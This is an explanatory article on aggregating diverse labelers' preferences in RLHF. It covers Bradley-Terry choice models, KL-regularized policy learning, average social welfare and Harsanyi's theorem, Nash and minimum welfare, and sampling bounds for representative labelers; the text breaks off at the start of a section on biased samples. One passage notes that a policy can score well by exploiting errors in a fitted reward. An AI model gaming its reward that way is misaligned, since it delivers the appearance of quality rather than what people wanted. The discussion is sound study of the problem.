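# Average Social Welfare as the Objective for Policies Learned from Diverse Labelers, and How Suboptimality and the Approximation Ratio Measure Success

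## Learning a policy from many people's comparisons

When an AI system is trained on human judgments, the people who supply them, called labelers, usually compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. If labelers disagree, the system can be trained to maximize average social welfare, which is the mean of the value each labeler gets from the system's behavior.

The standard technique for learning from such choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced a well-known early application, OpenAI's InstructGPT. Its labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and each ranking yields six to 36 pairwise comparisons. Human choices remain in use, and Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's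 crowd workers. Developers ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to judge two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

### Contexts, actions, policies and rewards

A context *s* is the situation in which the system acts. For a language model, the context is the prompt and any earlier conversation, and an action *a* is a response. A policy π gives a probability distribution over actions for each context, and π(a|s) is the probability of action *a* in context *s*. A language model is a policy, since it can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. A reward function r assigns a number r(s,a) to each pair of context and action, and a higher number means a better response.

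Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The question is who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", and another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a current source. The labeler prefers the second answer. The learner receives only that choice, not a reward, so it has to infer the reward.

Most of the theory starts from one-step problems, known as contextual bandits. A context arrives at random from a distribution ρ, the policy picks one action, and the next context has nothing to do with that pick. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, set up RLHF this way. If labeler i has reward function r_i, then the labeler's utility from a policy is the expected reward:

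J_i(π) = E[r_i(s,a)], with s drawn from ρ and a drawn from π(·|s).

Suppose there is a single prompt, and with probability 3/4 the policy gives a response worth 3 to the labeler, and with probability 1/4 it gives one worth 2. The labeler's utility is then 2.75.

In multi-step problems, called Markov decision processes, each action also affects which context comes next, and the policy's value is the expected sum of rewards. Labelers can then compare whole sequences of actions, and the sum of rewards over a sequence replaces the single reward in everything below.

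### A reward function for each labeler

There are k labelers, and nothing forces their reward functions to agree. To make the functions learnable, theorists usually assume a linear form:

r_i(s,a) = ⟨θ_i, φ(s,a)⟩.

Here φ(s,a) is a list of d known numbers, called features, that describe the response in its context and are the same for every labeler. The list θ_i contains labeler i's own unknown weights, one per feature. The angle brackets denote the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses this form, with a separate θ_i for each type of person.

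In a hypothetical example with two features, detail and warmth, labeler 1 has weights (3, 1) and so cares mostly about detail, while labeler 2 has weights (1, 3) and cares mostly about warmth.

| | Detail | Warmth | Reward to labeler 1 | Reward to labeler 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response a | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Response b | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The two labelers agree on what each response is like and disagree about which is better.

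Linearity is less restrictive than it looks, because φ can be a very complicated function of the text. In practice, φ comes from a language model with its last layer removed. Liu and colleagues count 768 numbers in φ for the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3. The stronger assumption is that φ is fixed in advance, so if it leaves out some quality of a response, no labeler in the model can care about that quality. Zhu and colleagues say they hold φ fixed only to simplify the analysis, and they note that InstructGPT's developers could keep training the features along with the weights.

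### From rewards to choices

People do not choose the better option every time. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns a difference in rewards into a probability of choice:

P(labeler i prefers a to b) = σ(β[r_i(s,a) − r_i(s,b)]), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two rewards are equal. The higher the sharpness β, the more reliably choices follow rewards. Labeler 1's rewards for a and b differ by 3 − 2 = 1, so with β = 1 the probability of choosing a is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), about 73%. With β = 5 the probability is above 99%, and with β = 0.1 it is about 52%, close to a coin flip.

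Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call β the temperature although it multiplies the rewards, while Zhu and colleagues mention a temperature that divides them. The probabilities depend only on the product of β and the reward gap, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves them unchanged. A value of β is therefore meaningful only once the scale of rewards is fixed. Gölz and colleagues fix the scale by requiring every utility to lie between 0 and 1.

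The formula also depends on nothing but the difference between the two rewards. Add any constant c to both and it cancels:

[r_i(s,a) + c] − [r_i(s,b) + c] = r_i(s,a) − r_i(s,b).

A labeler whose rewards for two responses are 3 and 2 chooses exactly like one whose rewards are 103 and 102. So comparisons can show how much better one response is than another, on the scale that β sets, but not whether either is good. Theorists who need a zero point have to choose one themselves. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) add a constant C₀ to every reward to keep all values positive. They point out that C₀ has no effect on the comparisons, but different choices of it may change which policy is best under their welfare objectives.

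The model cannot represent someone who tends to choose A over B, B over C and C over A, because no reward function would produce those choices. Zhong and colleagues need a separate method for such cycles.

### Fitting a reward, then a policy

RLHF has two steps. The first fits a reward function to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, which means picking the function under which the observed choices are most probable. With β set to 1, and with w_j and l_j for the winner and loser of comparison j, the fitted reward r̂ is the function r that maximizes

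Σ_j log σ(r(s_j, w_j) − r(s_j, l_j)).

If labeler 1 compares a and b a hundred times and picks a 73 times, the best-fitting gap is log(73/27), or about 0.99, close to the true value of 1. Another hundred comparisons could easily produce 69 or 77 wins for a, which would give an estimate of 0.80 or 1.21.

With linear rewards, the fit is an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. The learner can generalize because each choice gives it information about the weights, and hence about responses that nobody has compared. But it learns about the weights only along the directions in which the compared responses differ. For example, responses a and b differ by +0.5 in detail and −0.5 in warmth. A labeler with weights (5, 3) would have the same reward gap of 1 as labeler 1, whose weights are (3, 1), so the learner could not distinguish the two from any number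 of comparisons between a and b and would need comparisons of other pairs.

The second step looks for a policy with a high expected fitted reward. Left to itself, this search tends to go wrong. The fitted reward is only an estimate, and a policy can score well by exploiting its errors. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the true reward first rose and then fell as optimization went on. RLHF therefore keeps the new policy near a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a single prompt is

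KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_a π(a) log[π(a)/π_ref(a)].

In the version that Gölz and colleagues analyze, the learner picks the policy with the highest expected fitted reward among those whose divergence from the reference policy is at most some limit τ. Suppose the reference policy gives a and b equal probability. Moving all the probability to a produces a divergence of log 2, about 0.69, while a limit of 0.1 allows a's probability to rise from 50% to about 72%. The divergence is much larger for responses that the reference policy almost never gives, reaching 13.8 if all the probability moves to a one-in-a-million response.

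Practitioners mostly use a penalty instead of a hard limit. They maximize the expected reward minus λ times the divergence, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. InstructGPT's training applied such a penalty at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces one at a time. Gölz and colleagues prove the two versions equivalent, in that any policy the penalty produces is also optimal under a limit equal to that policy's own divergence. The penalized problem has an explicit solution:

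π(a|s) is proportional to π_ref(a|s) · exp(r̂(s,a)/λ).

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, inverts this formula to fit a policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. In the setting of Gölz and colleagues, DPO is equivalent to RLHF.

### One reward for everyone, or one for each

So far the comparisons have come from one labeler. Standard RLHF collects them from many and ignores who made each one. According to *PEBS* (2026), the learner pools all annotators' preferences into one likelihood and fits a single reward. This would be right if everyone shared the same reward function and differed only by chance. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the assumption that annotators are interchangeable and their conflicts are noisy observations of a common truth. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment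 from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) likewise finds that most RLHF methods treat disagreement as noise.

Pooling the comparisons hides the disagreement between labelers 1 and 2. At β = 1, labeler 1 picks response a 73% of the time and labeler 2 picks it 27% of the time. If each supplies half of the comparisons, response a wins 50% of them, and the fitted gap is zero. One person who found the responses equally good would produce the same win rate. Gölz and colleagues call the person with the pooled reward a "mythical user", whose utility best explains the data but who need not resemble any labeler.

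Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat the labeler's identity as one kind of "hidden context", meaning information that affects the choices but that the reward model doesn't receive. They imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but the poorer students lose advice they rely on. Pooling the comparisons combines people's preferences by a rule that nobody chose, which is in effect the Borda count, an old voting method.

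One small fix is to keep a common reward but give each labeler their own sharpness β_i. Liu and colleagues describe several such methods, which give careless labelers less influence and help when people differ in attention or expertise. These methods cannot represent labelers 1 and 2, because no positive β turns a 73% preference for a into a 27% one.

It is harder to tell how badly a pooled reward fits real individuals. *PEBS* cites a 2026 benchmark of individual users' preferences on which the best reward models reach 75.9% accuracy, but some of the errors may come from noise in the users' own choices. Even a perfect model of labeler 1 could predict the choice between a and b only 73% of the time.

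The other approach keeps the r_i separate. This requires knowing who made each comparison and estimating many more weights. With 100 labelers and 4,096 features, there are 409,600. Zhong and colleagues reduce this number by assuming that each labeler's weights are a mixture of a few shared patterns. With five patterns, it falls to about 21,000. They also let a "party" be either an individual or a group of stakeholders. If it is a group, its members' comparisons are still pooled.

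Separate rewards can be used to give each user a separate policy, but if everyone gets the same policy, someone has to settle the users' disagreements. Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with three options. Half the population values A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Every pair splits evenly in the pooled data, so a single fitted reward is the same for all three options, and an arbitrary tie-break may choose A or C, which leaves half the people with nothing. Separate rewards show that B gives everyone ½. A learner with these rewards will choose B if it maximizes the lowest value that any party gets (the egalitarian rule) or the geometric mean of the parties' values (the Nash rule).

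The example is weaker evidence against pooling than it first appears. All three options have the same mean value, ½, so a learner that maximizes the mean loses nothing by picking A. A policy that flips a coin between A and C also gives each half an expected value of ½, which is as good as B by all three rules. B has an advantage only when policies must always give the same response to the same prompt, as Zhong and colleagues require in their reward-based analysis. Whether pooling does harm therefore depends on the rule for combining people's values, which cannot be determined by collecting more comparisons. Zhong and colleagues weight all parties equally, call this a normative choice, and leave it to others to decide who counts as a party.

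## Average social welfare and the case for it

The simplest way to combine people's values is to take their mean. If k labelers get utilities J_1(π) to J_k(π) from a policy π, its average social welfare is

W(π) = (1/k) Σ_i J_i(π).

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) make average social welfare, W, the objective for learning a policy from many labelers. Economists call it utilitarian welfare. Dividing by the number of labelers, k, does not change which policy is best, because k is fixed, but it keeps W on the scale of a single person's utility. W covers only the labelers, and Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that they represent the population whose preferences the system should follow.

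With linear rewards, W is easy to compute. Labeler i's utility is the expected value of ⟨θ_i, φ(s,a)⟩, and all labelers share the same features, so averaging the utilities amounts to averaging the weights:

W(π) = (1/k) Σ_i E[⟨θ_i, φ(s,a)⟩] = E[⟨θ̄, φ(s,a)⟩], where θ̄ = (1/k) Σ_i θ_i.

A policy's average welfare is therefore its value to an imaginary person with the mean weights θ̄. Suppose two new labelers each care about a single feature, with weights θ_1 = (1, 0) and θ_2 = (0, 1).

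| | Features | Reward to labeler 1 | Reward to labeler 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response a | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Response b | (3/4, 0) | 3/4 | 0 | 3/8 |

The mean weights are (1/2, 1/2). Applying them to the features gives 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 for a and 3/8 + 0 = 3/8 for b, which matches the last column. A policy that gives a with probability p has welfare 3/8 + p/8, so the best policy always gives a. Labeler 1 prefers b and so has a motive to misreport.

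This property is a large part of the average's practical appeal. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) explain in *The Sign Estimator* that a developer who knows the mean utility function can fine-tune a policy for the whole population exactly as for one user. The second step of RLHF then needs only the mean weights, not each labeler's own. It doesn't need their overall size, because doubling every mean weight has the same effect as halving the KL penalty.

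The person with the mean weights is generally not the "mythical user" whose reward best fits the pooled comparisons.

### Comparing one person's units with another's

Adding a constant to all of one labeler's rewards changes the welfare of every policy equally, so it doesn't affect how the policies rank, but multiplying those rewards by a constant can. Suppose labeler 1's rewards are s times as large as in the table. The welfare of a is then (s + 1)/4 and that of b is 3s/8, so b is better whenever s is above 2, even though both labelers rank the responses as before.

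W therefore makes sense only if a one-unit gain to one person is as large as a one-unit gain to another, a requirement economists call interpersonal comparability of utility differences. Comparison data cannot establish it, because larger rewards with a proportionally lower sharpness produce the same choice probabilities.

Models of learning from diverse labelers usually limit each labeler's influence through their technical assumptions. Kleine Buening and colleagues require the length of every θ_i to be at most B. This caps each labeler's influence but does not equalize it, since a labeler whose weights have length B/100 has very little effect on the mean. Zhong and colleagues go further and assume that all parties' weights have lengths of the same order, which rules out a party that hardly cares about anything.

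Another common assumption limits the range of rewards. Halpern and colleagues assume that every annotator's rewards lie between 0 and 1, which is again only a cap. A stricter version stretches each person's rewards so that the worst response gets 0 and the best gets 1. In the example above, labeler 1 would then value a at 0 and b at 1, labeler 2 would value them at 1 and 0, and the two responses would tie. Adding a response c with features (0, 0), which is worth nothing to anybody, breaks the tie. Labeler 1's stretched rewards for a, b and c become 2/3, 1 and 0, and labeler 2's become 1, 0 and 0, so the average is 5/6 for a and 1/2 for b. Stretching also gives a person with little at stake in the answer the same influence as a person with a lot at stake.

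The assumption with the most practical effect, made by Kleine Buening and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues, and Aouad and colleagues, is that everyone has the same sharpness β. Under this assumption, a labeler who answers more erratically is treated as having a weaker preference. With β = 1, a labeler who picks one response 73% of the time counts as preferring it by one unit, and one who picks it 95% of the time by three.

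Suppose an attentive labeler, whose true sharpness β is 3, prefers b by one unit, while a tired labeler, whose true sharpness is 1/2, prefers a by two. The attentive labeler picks b 95% of the time, and the tired one picks a 73% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 for both infers gaps of three and one, so it chooses b even though a has the higher true average welfare.

Aouad and colleagues describe users whose choices hardly vary as those who care most, adding in parentheses "or have the most informed opinion". But caring strongly is different from being well informed. A doctor may always pick the correct medical answer without caring much which answer the model gives, while a patient with a lot at stake may be guessing.

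Estimating a separate sharpness for each labeler works if all labelers share a reward function, because an erratic labeler then stands out. If each has a different reward function, the problem remains, because the data still determine only the product of sharpness and reward. Halpern and colleagues mention that the time a person takes to answer can carry information about intensity, but some people are simply faster than others, so it is also unclear whether response times can be compared across people.

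Many economists reject comparisons of utility between people. Ng defends them in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, drawing on the 19th-century economist Francis Edgeworth's proposal to use the smallest perceivable increase in happiness as a unit. Assuming an equal β is a little like using Edgeworth's unit, since a difference that a person detects 73% of the time counts as one unit for everybody. But Edgeworth's unit measures happiness, while the consistency of a labeler's answers also depends on attention, expertise and working speed. An equal β is therefore a convenient convention, and is least plausible where labelers differ a lot in care or knowledge.

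### Harsanyi's theorem

Even with comparable units, there are other ways to combine utilities, so the mean needs an argument. The best-known one comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, and Aouad and colleagues cite it as the justification for aiming at average utility in RLHF. The theorem is about lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. A policy is a lottery over responses, so the theorem seems a natural fit. It has four premises:

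1. Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, the person can rank all lotteries consistently, small changes in probability don't cause jumps in the ranking, and mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't reverse their order. Such a person acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function u_i.
2. Society's preferences between lotteries satisfy the same axioms, so there is also a social utility function V.
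3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent too. Economists call this Pareto indifference.
4. Society treats people symmetrically, so it doesn't matter who occupies which position.

V is therefore the sum of the individual utilities, up to a change of zero point and unit. For a fixed number of people, the sum and the mean rank policies the same way.

A case with two people shows how the premises lead there. Response x gives them utilities (1, 0), response y gives (0, 1), and response z gives (1/2, 1/2). A policy that flips a coin between x and y gives each person an expected utility of 1/2, exactly what z gives. Both people are therefore indifferent between the coin flip and z, and by Pareto indifference society is too. But society also maximizes expected utility, so the coin flip's social value is halfway between V(x) and V(y). Hence

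V(z) = ½V(x) + ½V(y).

By symmetry, V(x) = V(y), so all three responses are equally good for society. The general proof applies the same reasoning to every mixture, so V has to be linear in people's utilities. Anyone who thinks z is better than x because z is more equal must reject one of the premises.

The theorem does not determine the units in which each person's utility is measured. If u_1 represents a person's preferences between lotteries, so does 3u_1. Without symmetry, the premises yield only a weighted sum, and tripling u_1 while dividing its weight by three leaves that sum unchanged. Equal weights are meaningful only after someone has decided how to compare units across people. The theorem therefore supports adding utilities more strongly than it supports giving every labeler's reward function the weight 1/k.

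Harsanyi's utilities also differ from the rewards in RLHF. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their utilities are over definite outcomes, while Harsanyi's are over lotteries. Suppose a labeler picks a decent answer over a poor one 73% of the time, and an excellent answer over a decent one equally often. With β = 1, the rewards for poor, decent and excellent answers could be 0, 1 and 2. J_i is then the same for a policy that always gives decent answers and one that gives poor answers half the time and excellent answers the other half. The labeler may much prefer the reliable policy, but we would have to ask them to compare policies to find out, and they ordinarily compare only pairs of responses.

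#### Whether the theorem supports utilitarianism

Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, argued that the theorem has no bearing on utilitarianism in the traditional sense, which is about the sum of well-being. The function u_i represents a person's choices between lotteries, and the premises don't make it a measure of how well off that person is. Suppose each person's u_i is the square root of their well-being, so that they are indifferent between a sure well-being of 4 and an even chance of 16 or 0. If two people can have well-being (4, 4) or (9, 1), Harsanyi's sum is the same for both options, since 2 + 2 = 3 + 1. But total well-being is 8 in the first case and 10 in the second, so a traditional utilitarian would choose the second. On this reading, Harsanyi's rule gives priority to the badly off whenever people are cautious about risks to their own well-being.

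In *Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi against this objection, which assumes that "well-being" already refers to a quantity with an exact scale that u_i might fail to match. Greaves argues that the word was never that precise. We can say that one person gained more than another, but ordinary usage doesn't settle whether the gain was 1.5 or 1.7 times as large. If so, choices between lotteries are a reasonable way to make the scale precise, and Harsanyi has supported utilitarianism as well as anyone could coherently ask.

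This reply works only if there is no independent scale of well-being. Edgeworth's unit provides such a scale, so Sen's objection still applies for anyone who accepts that unit. The objection is stronger in RLHF, because the learner doesn't observe choices between lotteries either. How consistently a labeler picks one response over another could differ from how the labeler would gamble, and both could differ from how much good the response does the labeler.

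Other critics reject Harsanyi's premises. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the premise that society maximizes expected utility. If option x gives everything to one of two people and option y gives everything to the other, a coin flip between x and y seems fairer than choosing x, but Harsanyi's premises make the coin flip and x equally good. A defender can answer that if people mind unfair procedures, their utilities should already reflect it.

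Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue that society should decide as it would with full information, which gives a reason to doubt the Pareto premise. Both people are indifferent between the coin flip and z, but the coin flip is certain to leave one of them with nothing. An egalitarian who knew how the coin would land would choose z either way, so on their view an egalitarian should also choose z before the flip. The drawback is that society may then overrule people's judgments of their own prospects even when they all agree.

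Both objections are somewhat weaker if the same people use a model many times. A policy that flips the coin again for each of a thousand prompts gives each person a good answer about half the time, so the result is nearly as equal as always giving z. The objections matter more for high-stakes answers that a person gets only once.

### Nash welfare, the minimum and the power means

W depends only on total utility, not on how it is divided among people. Halpern and colleagues illustrate this with two responses. One gives everybody a utility of 2, while the other gives half the people 3 and half the people 1. Both average 2, but the equal response has a higher minimum (2 against 1) and a higher Nash welfare, which is the product of utilities (with two people, 4 against 3).

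The average, the product and the minimum all belong to one family of formulas, the power means. For positive utilities v_1 to v_k,

M_p(v) = ((1/k) Σ_i v_i^p)^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks policies the same way as the product, and as p goes to minus infinity it becomes the minimum. Lower values of p give more weight to the badly off. The table applies four members of the family to Halpern and colleagues' example. The last column shows how much the better-off half would have to get, with the others still at 1, for the unequal response to be as good as one that gives everyone 2.

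| Rule | 2 for everyone | 3 for half, 1 for half | Amount needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Nash welfare (p = 0) | 2 | 1.73 | 4 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 2 | 1.5 | No amount is enough |
| Minimum (p → −∞) | 2 | 1 | No amount is enough |

The last two rows are a reason to be wary of a very low p. Suppose one response gives 99 people a utility of 10 and one person a utility of 1, while another gives all 100 people 1.1. A learner that maximizes the minimum picks the second, even though the average falls from 9.91 to 1.1. But a learner that maximizes the average will pick a response that makes one person worse off by any amount if the others gain enough in total.

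Theorists derive the power means from properties that a reasonable rule should have. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) mentions monotonicity (raising someone's utility never makes things worse), symmetry between people, and indifference to the common scale on which utilities are expressed. It also shows how to estimate p from a decision-maker's past choices between policies when the utilities of everyone affected are known. If each person's weight is also known, the number of choices needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. This method could reveal which p a public official has been using, but it can't determine which p is right.

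Zhong and colleagues point out that, within the family, only the average is unaffected by each person's zero point, and only Nash welfare is unaffected by each person's scale. In the earlier example of two labelers with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), tripling labeler 1's rewards makes b better than a on average, but it triples the product for every policy, so the Nash ranking doesn't change. Adding 1 to labeler 2's rewards doesn't change the average ranking, but it raises the product for b from 0 to 3/4, equal to the product for a. Nash welfare therefore doesn't need comparable units across people, but it does need a meaningful zero for each person. The minimum is more demanding than either, since it requires knowing who is worse off than whom.

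Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use a different family:

(1/α) log((1/k) Σ_i exp(α r_i)).

The formula gives the average at α = 0 and approaches the minimum as α goes to minus infinity. It also works for negative rewards, and adding the same constant to everyone's rewards doesn't change any decision. With α = −1, the response that gives 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half scores 1.57, while the response that gives everyone 2 scores 2.

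Park and colleagues apply their formula to each response and then take the expected value over the policy's responses. Zhong and colleagues first compute each party's expected utility from the policy and then combine the utilities. The order affects the minimum but not the average. For example, a policy might flip a coin between response x, which gives two people utilities (1, 0), and response y, which gives them (0, 1). Each person's expected utility is 1/2, so computing expected utilities first gives a minimum of 1/2. Taking the minimum for each response first gives 0 for both x and y, so the policy's expected value is 0.

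Each order violates one of Harsanyi's premises. If we take expected utilities first, the coin flip is better than both responses it mixes, which is impossible if society maximizes expected utility. If we take the minimum first, the coin flip is worse than z, although both people are indifferent between them. The theorem supports the average because any symmetric rule that favors equality must violate one of these premises.

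### Putting the alternatives into practice

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a policy to maximize the expected reward of the worst-off group, with the usual KL penalty. They worry that a single reward model will neglect minorities in favor of the majority. Their algorithm starts with a fixed number of reward models, then alternates between assigning each user to the model that best explains the user's choices and refitting the models. It then trains the policy, at each step favoring the group with the lowest expected reward.

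In a small experiment with GPT-2 and film reviews, 80% of the simulated feedback favored positive sentiment and 20% favored short responses. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long text, while MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was positive and concise. In a larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated the annotators. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

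Chakraborty and colleagues trained versions of the language model Tulu2-7B and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained models' answers to the original model's. On one dataset, MaxMin-RLHF won 57.8% of the time by one group's standards and 55.6% by the other's. A single reward model trained on data where one group outnumbered the other ten to one led to win rates of 56% and 45%. But the MaxMin reward models were trained on groups of equal size, so a fairer baseline is a single reward model trained on equal groups, which led to win rates of 55.9% and 52.6%. Across all three datasets, the gains over that baseline range from less than one percentage point to eight, measured on only 50 test prompts.

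More importantly, both groups did better than under the equal-groups baseline, so the average win rate rose too. The experiments compare separate reward models with a pooled one. They don't include a policy that maximizes the average of the two groups' separately learned rewards, so they are evidence against pooling rather than against maximizing the average.

A different approach is to accept only changes that leave nobody worse off. *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) starts from an existing policy and users' rankings of its outputs. The new policy must give each user at least as much expected reward as the old one, under any rewards consistent with that user's ranking. Moving probability from one output to another meets this requirement if every user ranks the second output at least as high as the first. The method doesn't require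 a common unit for comparing users' rewards or information about how strongly people care.

Farajzadeh and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot that travels to a goal. Two rankers wanted short routes, but only one of them wanted the robot to avoid certain gray regions. The table shows the improvement over the initial policy, in standard deviations of that policy's reward.

| Method | Ranker 1 | Ranker 2 | Equal mixture of both rewards |
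|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the true rewards | 0.84 | −0.40 | 0.55 |
| Self-play preference optimization | 1.80 | −0.22 | 1.77 |
| Stochastic dominance | 0.62 | 0.44 | 1.09 |

Only stochastic dominance helped both rankers, but self-play, which trains on preferences between the policy's own outputs, produced a much larger average gain. The method given the true rewards produced the smallest average gain, so the results reflect both each method's objective and how well the method optimized it.

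The requirement that nobody loses also makes the result depend on the initial policy. In the two-labeler example, labeler 1 prefers b and labeler 2 prefers a, so shifting probability in either direction would hurt one of them. If the initial policy always gives b, average welfare stays at 3/8, although 1/2 is achievable. That may be reasonable if there is some reason to consider the initial policy fair, but there is no obvious reason to consider a model fair before alignment.

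Zhong and colleagues show that most of the learning can be independent of the choice of objective. Their method estimates a reward function for each party and builds a set around it of other reward functions that are also plausible given the data. It then scores every policy by the lowest welfare consistent with those sets and picks the one with the highest score. Welfare can be the average, Nash welfare or the minimum. Only the formula in the last step changes, and the guarantees on how much welfare the policy loses have the same form for all three.

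They tested the Nash version in a simulation with three contexts, nine actions and 24 parties in three equal clusters, where half the parties supplied twice as many comparisons as the rest. At every sample size, it came closer to the best possible Nash welfare than a pooled reward did. Reweighting the pooled data so that each party counted equally still left a substantial gap, even with more data. The Nash policy also did better than the pooled policy on average and minimum welfare. In this simulation, keeping track of who made each comparison mattered more than which of the three objectives was used.

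The framework only allows policies that always give the same response to the same prompt. This restriction doesn't lower the best achievable average, because W is linear in the policy's probabilities and some single response per prompt is always among the best. But it can greatly lower the best achievable Nash welfare and minimum utility. Suppose there is a single prompt and x and y are the only responses available. Every allowed policy then gives one person a utility of 0, so its Nash welfare and minimum are both 0, while choosing between x and y by coin flip would give each person an expected utility of 1/2.

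## When a group of labelers represents a population

W is an average over k labelers, but a policy usually serves far more people than that. The developer's real aim is high average welfare in the whole population,

W_pop(π) = E[J_i(π)], with person i drawn at random from the population.

Kleine Buening and colleagues can maximize W and ignore W_pop because they assume that the labelers are representative. This assumption is much more plausible under some meanings of "representative" than under others.

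### What "representative" can mean

In the strictest sense, labelers represent a population when they are a random sample of it, with everyone equally likely to be chosen. W is then an unbiased estimate of W_pop for any policy fixed in advance, and its likely error is easy to calculate.

A weaker sense of "represents" requires only that the labelers match the population on listed traits, such as age, gender and ethnicity. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) uses this sense and distinguishes it from diversity. A pool with equal numbers of Christians, Muslims, Hindus and atheists is diverse, but it matches the population of very few countries. A match on traits guarantees that the labelers' average rewards equal the population's only if labelers have the same average rewards as other people with the same traits.

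Labelers represent a population for the purpose of average social welfare if their average reward matches the population's. With linear rewards, it is enough for the labelers' mean weights θ̄ to equal the population's. If half the population has weights (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1), a single labeler with weights (1/2, 1/2) is perfectly representative. The same labeler would represent the population poorly if the objective were Nash welfare or the minimum. Checking whether average rewards match requires knowing the population's rewards, which the developer hired the labelers to reveal, so developers instead choose labelers at random or by their traits.

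Whether representativeness matters depends on why the developer asks people. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, it does not matter if annotators merely apply the designers' own standards to more cases than the designers could handle, but it matters a great deal if they have a right to decide, as a kind of randomly chosen "mini-legislature". Average welfare requires it for a different reason. Each labeler's choices are evidence about that labeler's own utility, so the learner has no evidence about members of a missing group.

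### Sampling error with random labelers

Suppose there is one prompt with m possible actions, all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the developer draws k labelers independently at random. To isolate the sampling error, assume the learner is given each labeler's exact utilities, although in practice it must estimate them from a limited number of comparisons.

For a single action, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the labelers' average differs from the population's by more than ε:

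Pr(error > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2kε²).

The chance that this happens for at least one of the m actions is at most m times as large. Setting 2m exp(−2kε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(log(2m/δ) / (2k)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every action's average among the labelers is within ε of its population average. With 100 actions, 1,000 labelers and δ = 0.05, ε is √(8.29/2000), or about 0.064.

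The labelers' favorite action â may not be the population's favorite a*. In the worst case, the labelers overrate â by ε and underrate a* by ε. Writing U for an action's population average and Û for its average among the labelers,

U(â) ≥ Û(â) − ε ≥ Û(a*) − ε ≥ U(a*) − 2ε.

The population therefore loses at most 2ε, or about 0.13, when the policy follows the labelers. Randomized policies have the same error bound, because the error for a mixture of actions is an average of the errors for the individual actions.

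The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula, and the number of actions has little effect. With 1,000 prompts and 100 responses to each, there are 100,000 averages to estimate, but ε rises only from 0.064 to 0.087. The number of labelers matters more. Halving ε takes four times as many labelers, and reaching an ε of 0.01 with 100 actions takes about 41,500 labelers. The bound is conservative because it holds for any distribution of utilities and for all the actions at once. For one action chosen in advance, the 95% margin of error with 1,000 people is at most about 0.03.

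Real labelers see only a few of the prompts. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, analyzes this situation by letting the learner see random pairs of a person and an issue, where each pair reveals one person's view on one issue. For issues with two options, such as which of two responses is better, Qiu proves that the policy that agrees best with the sample is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within 2ε of the best available policy. The number of pairs must be at least a constant times

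(V/ε²) · (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)).

V, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the set of available policies is. It is the largest number of issues on which those policies can produce every combination of answers. V is 10 if the developer can settle ten yes-or-no issues independently, but only 1 if the choice is between answering yes to everything and no to everything. A more flexible set needs more data because one of its policies is more likely to fit the sample by luck.

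Qiu measures success by how often the policy agrees with a random person on a random issue. This measure doesn't reflect how strongly people care, so the guarantee is about agreement rather than average welfare.

### Biased samples

These guarantees all depend on random sampling. Suppose the population is 70% group 1 and 30% group 2, but the labelers are split evenly.

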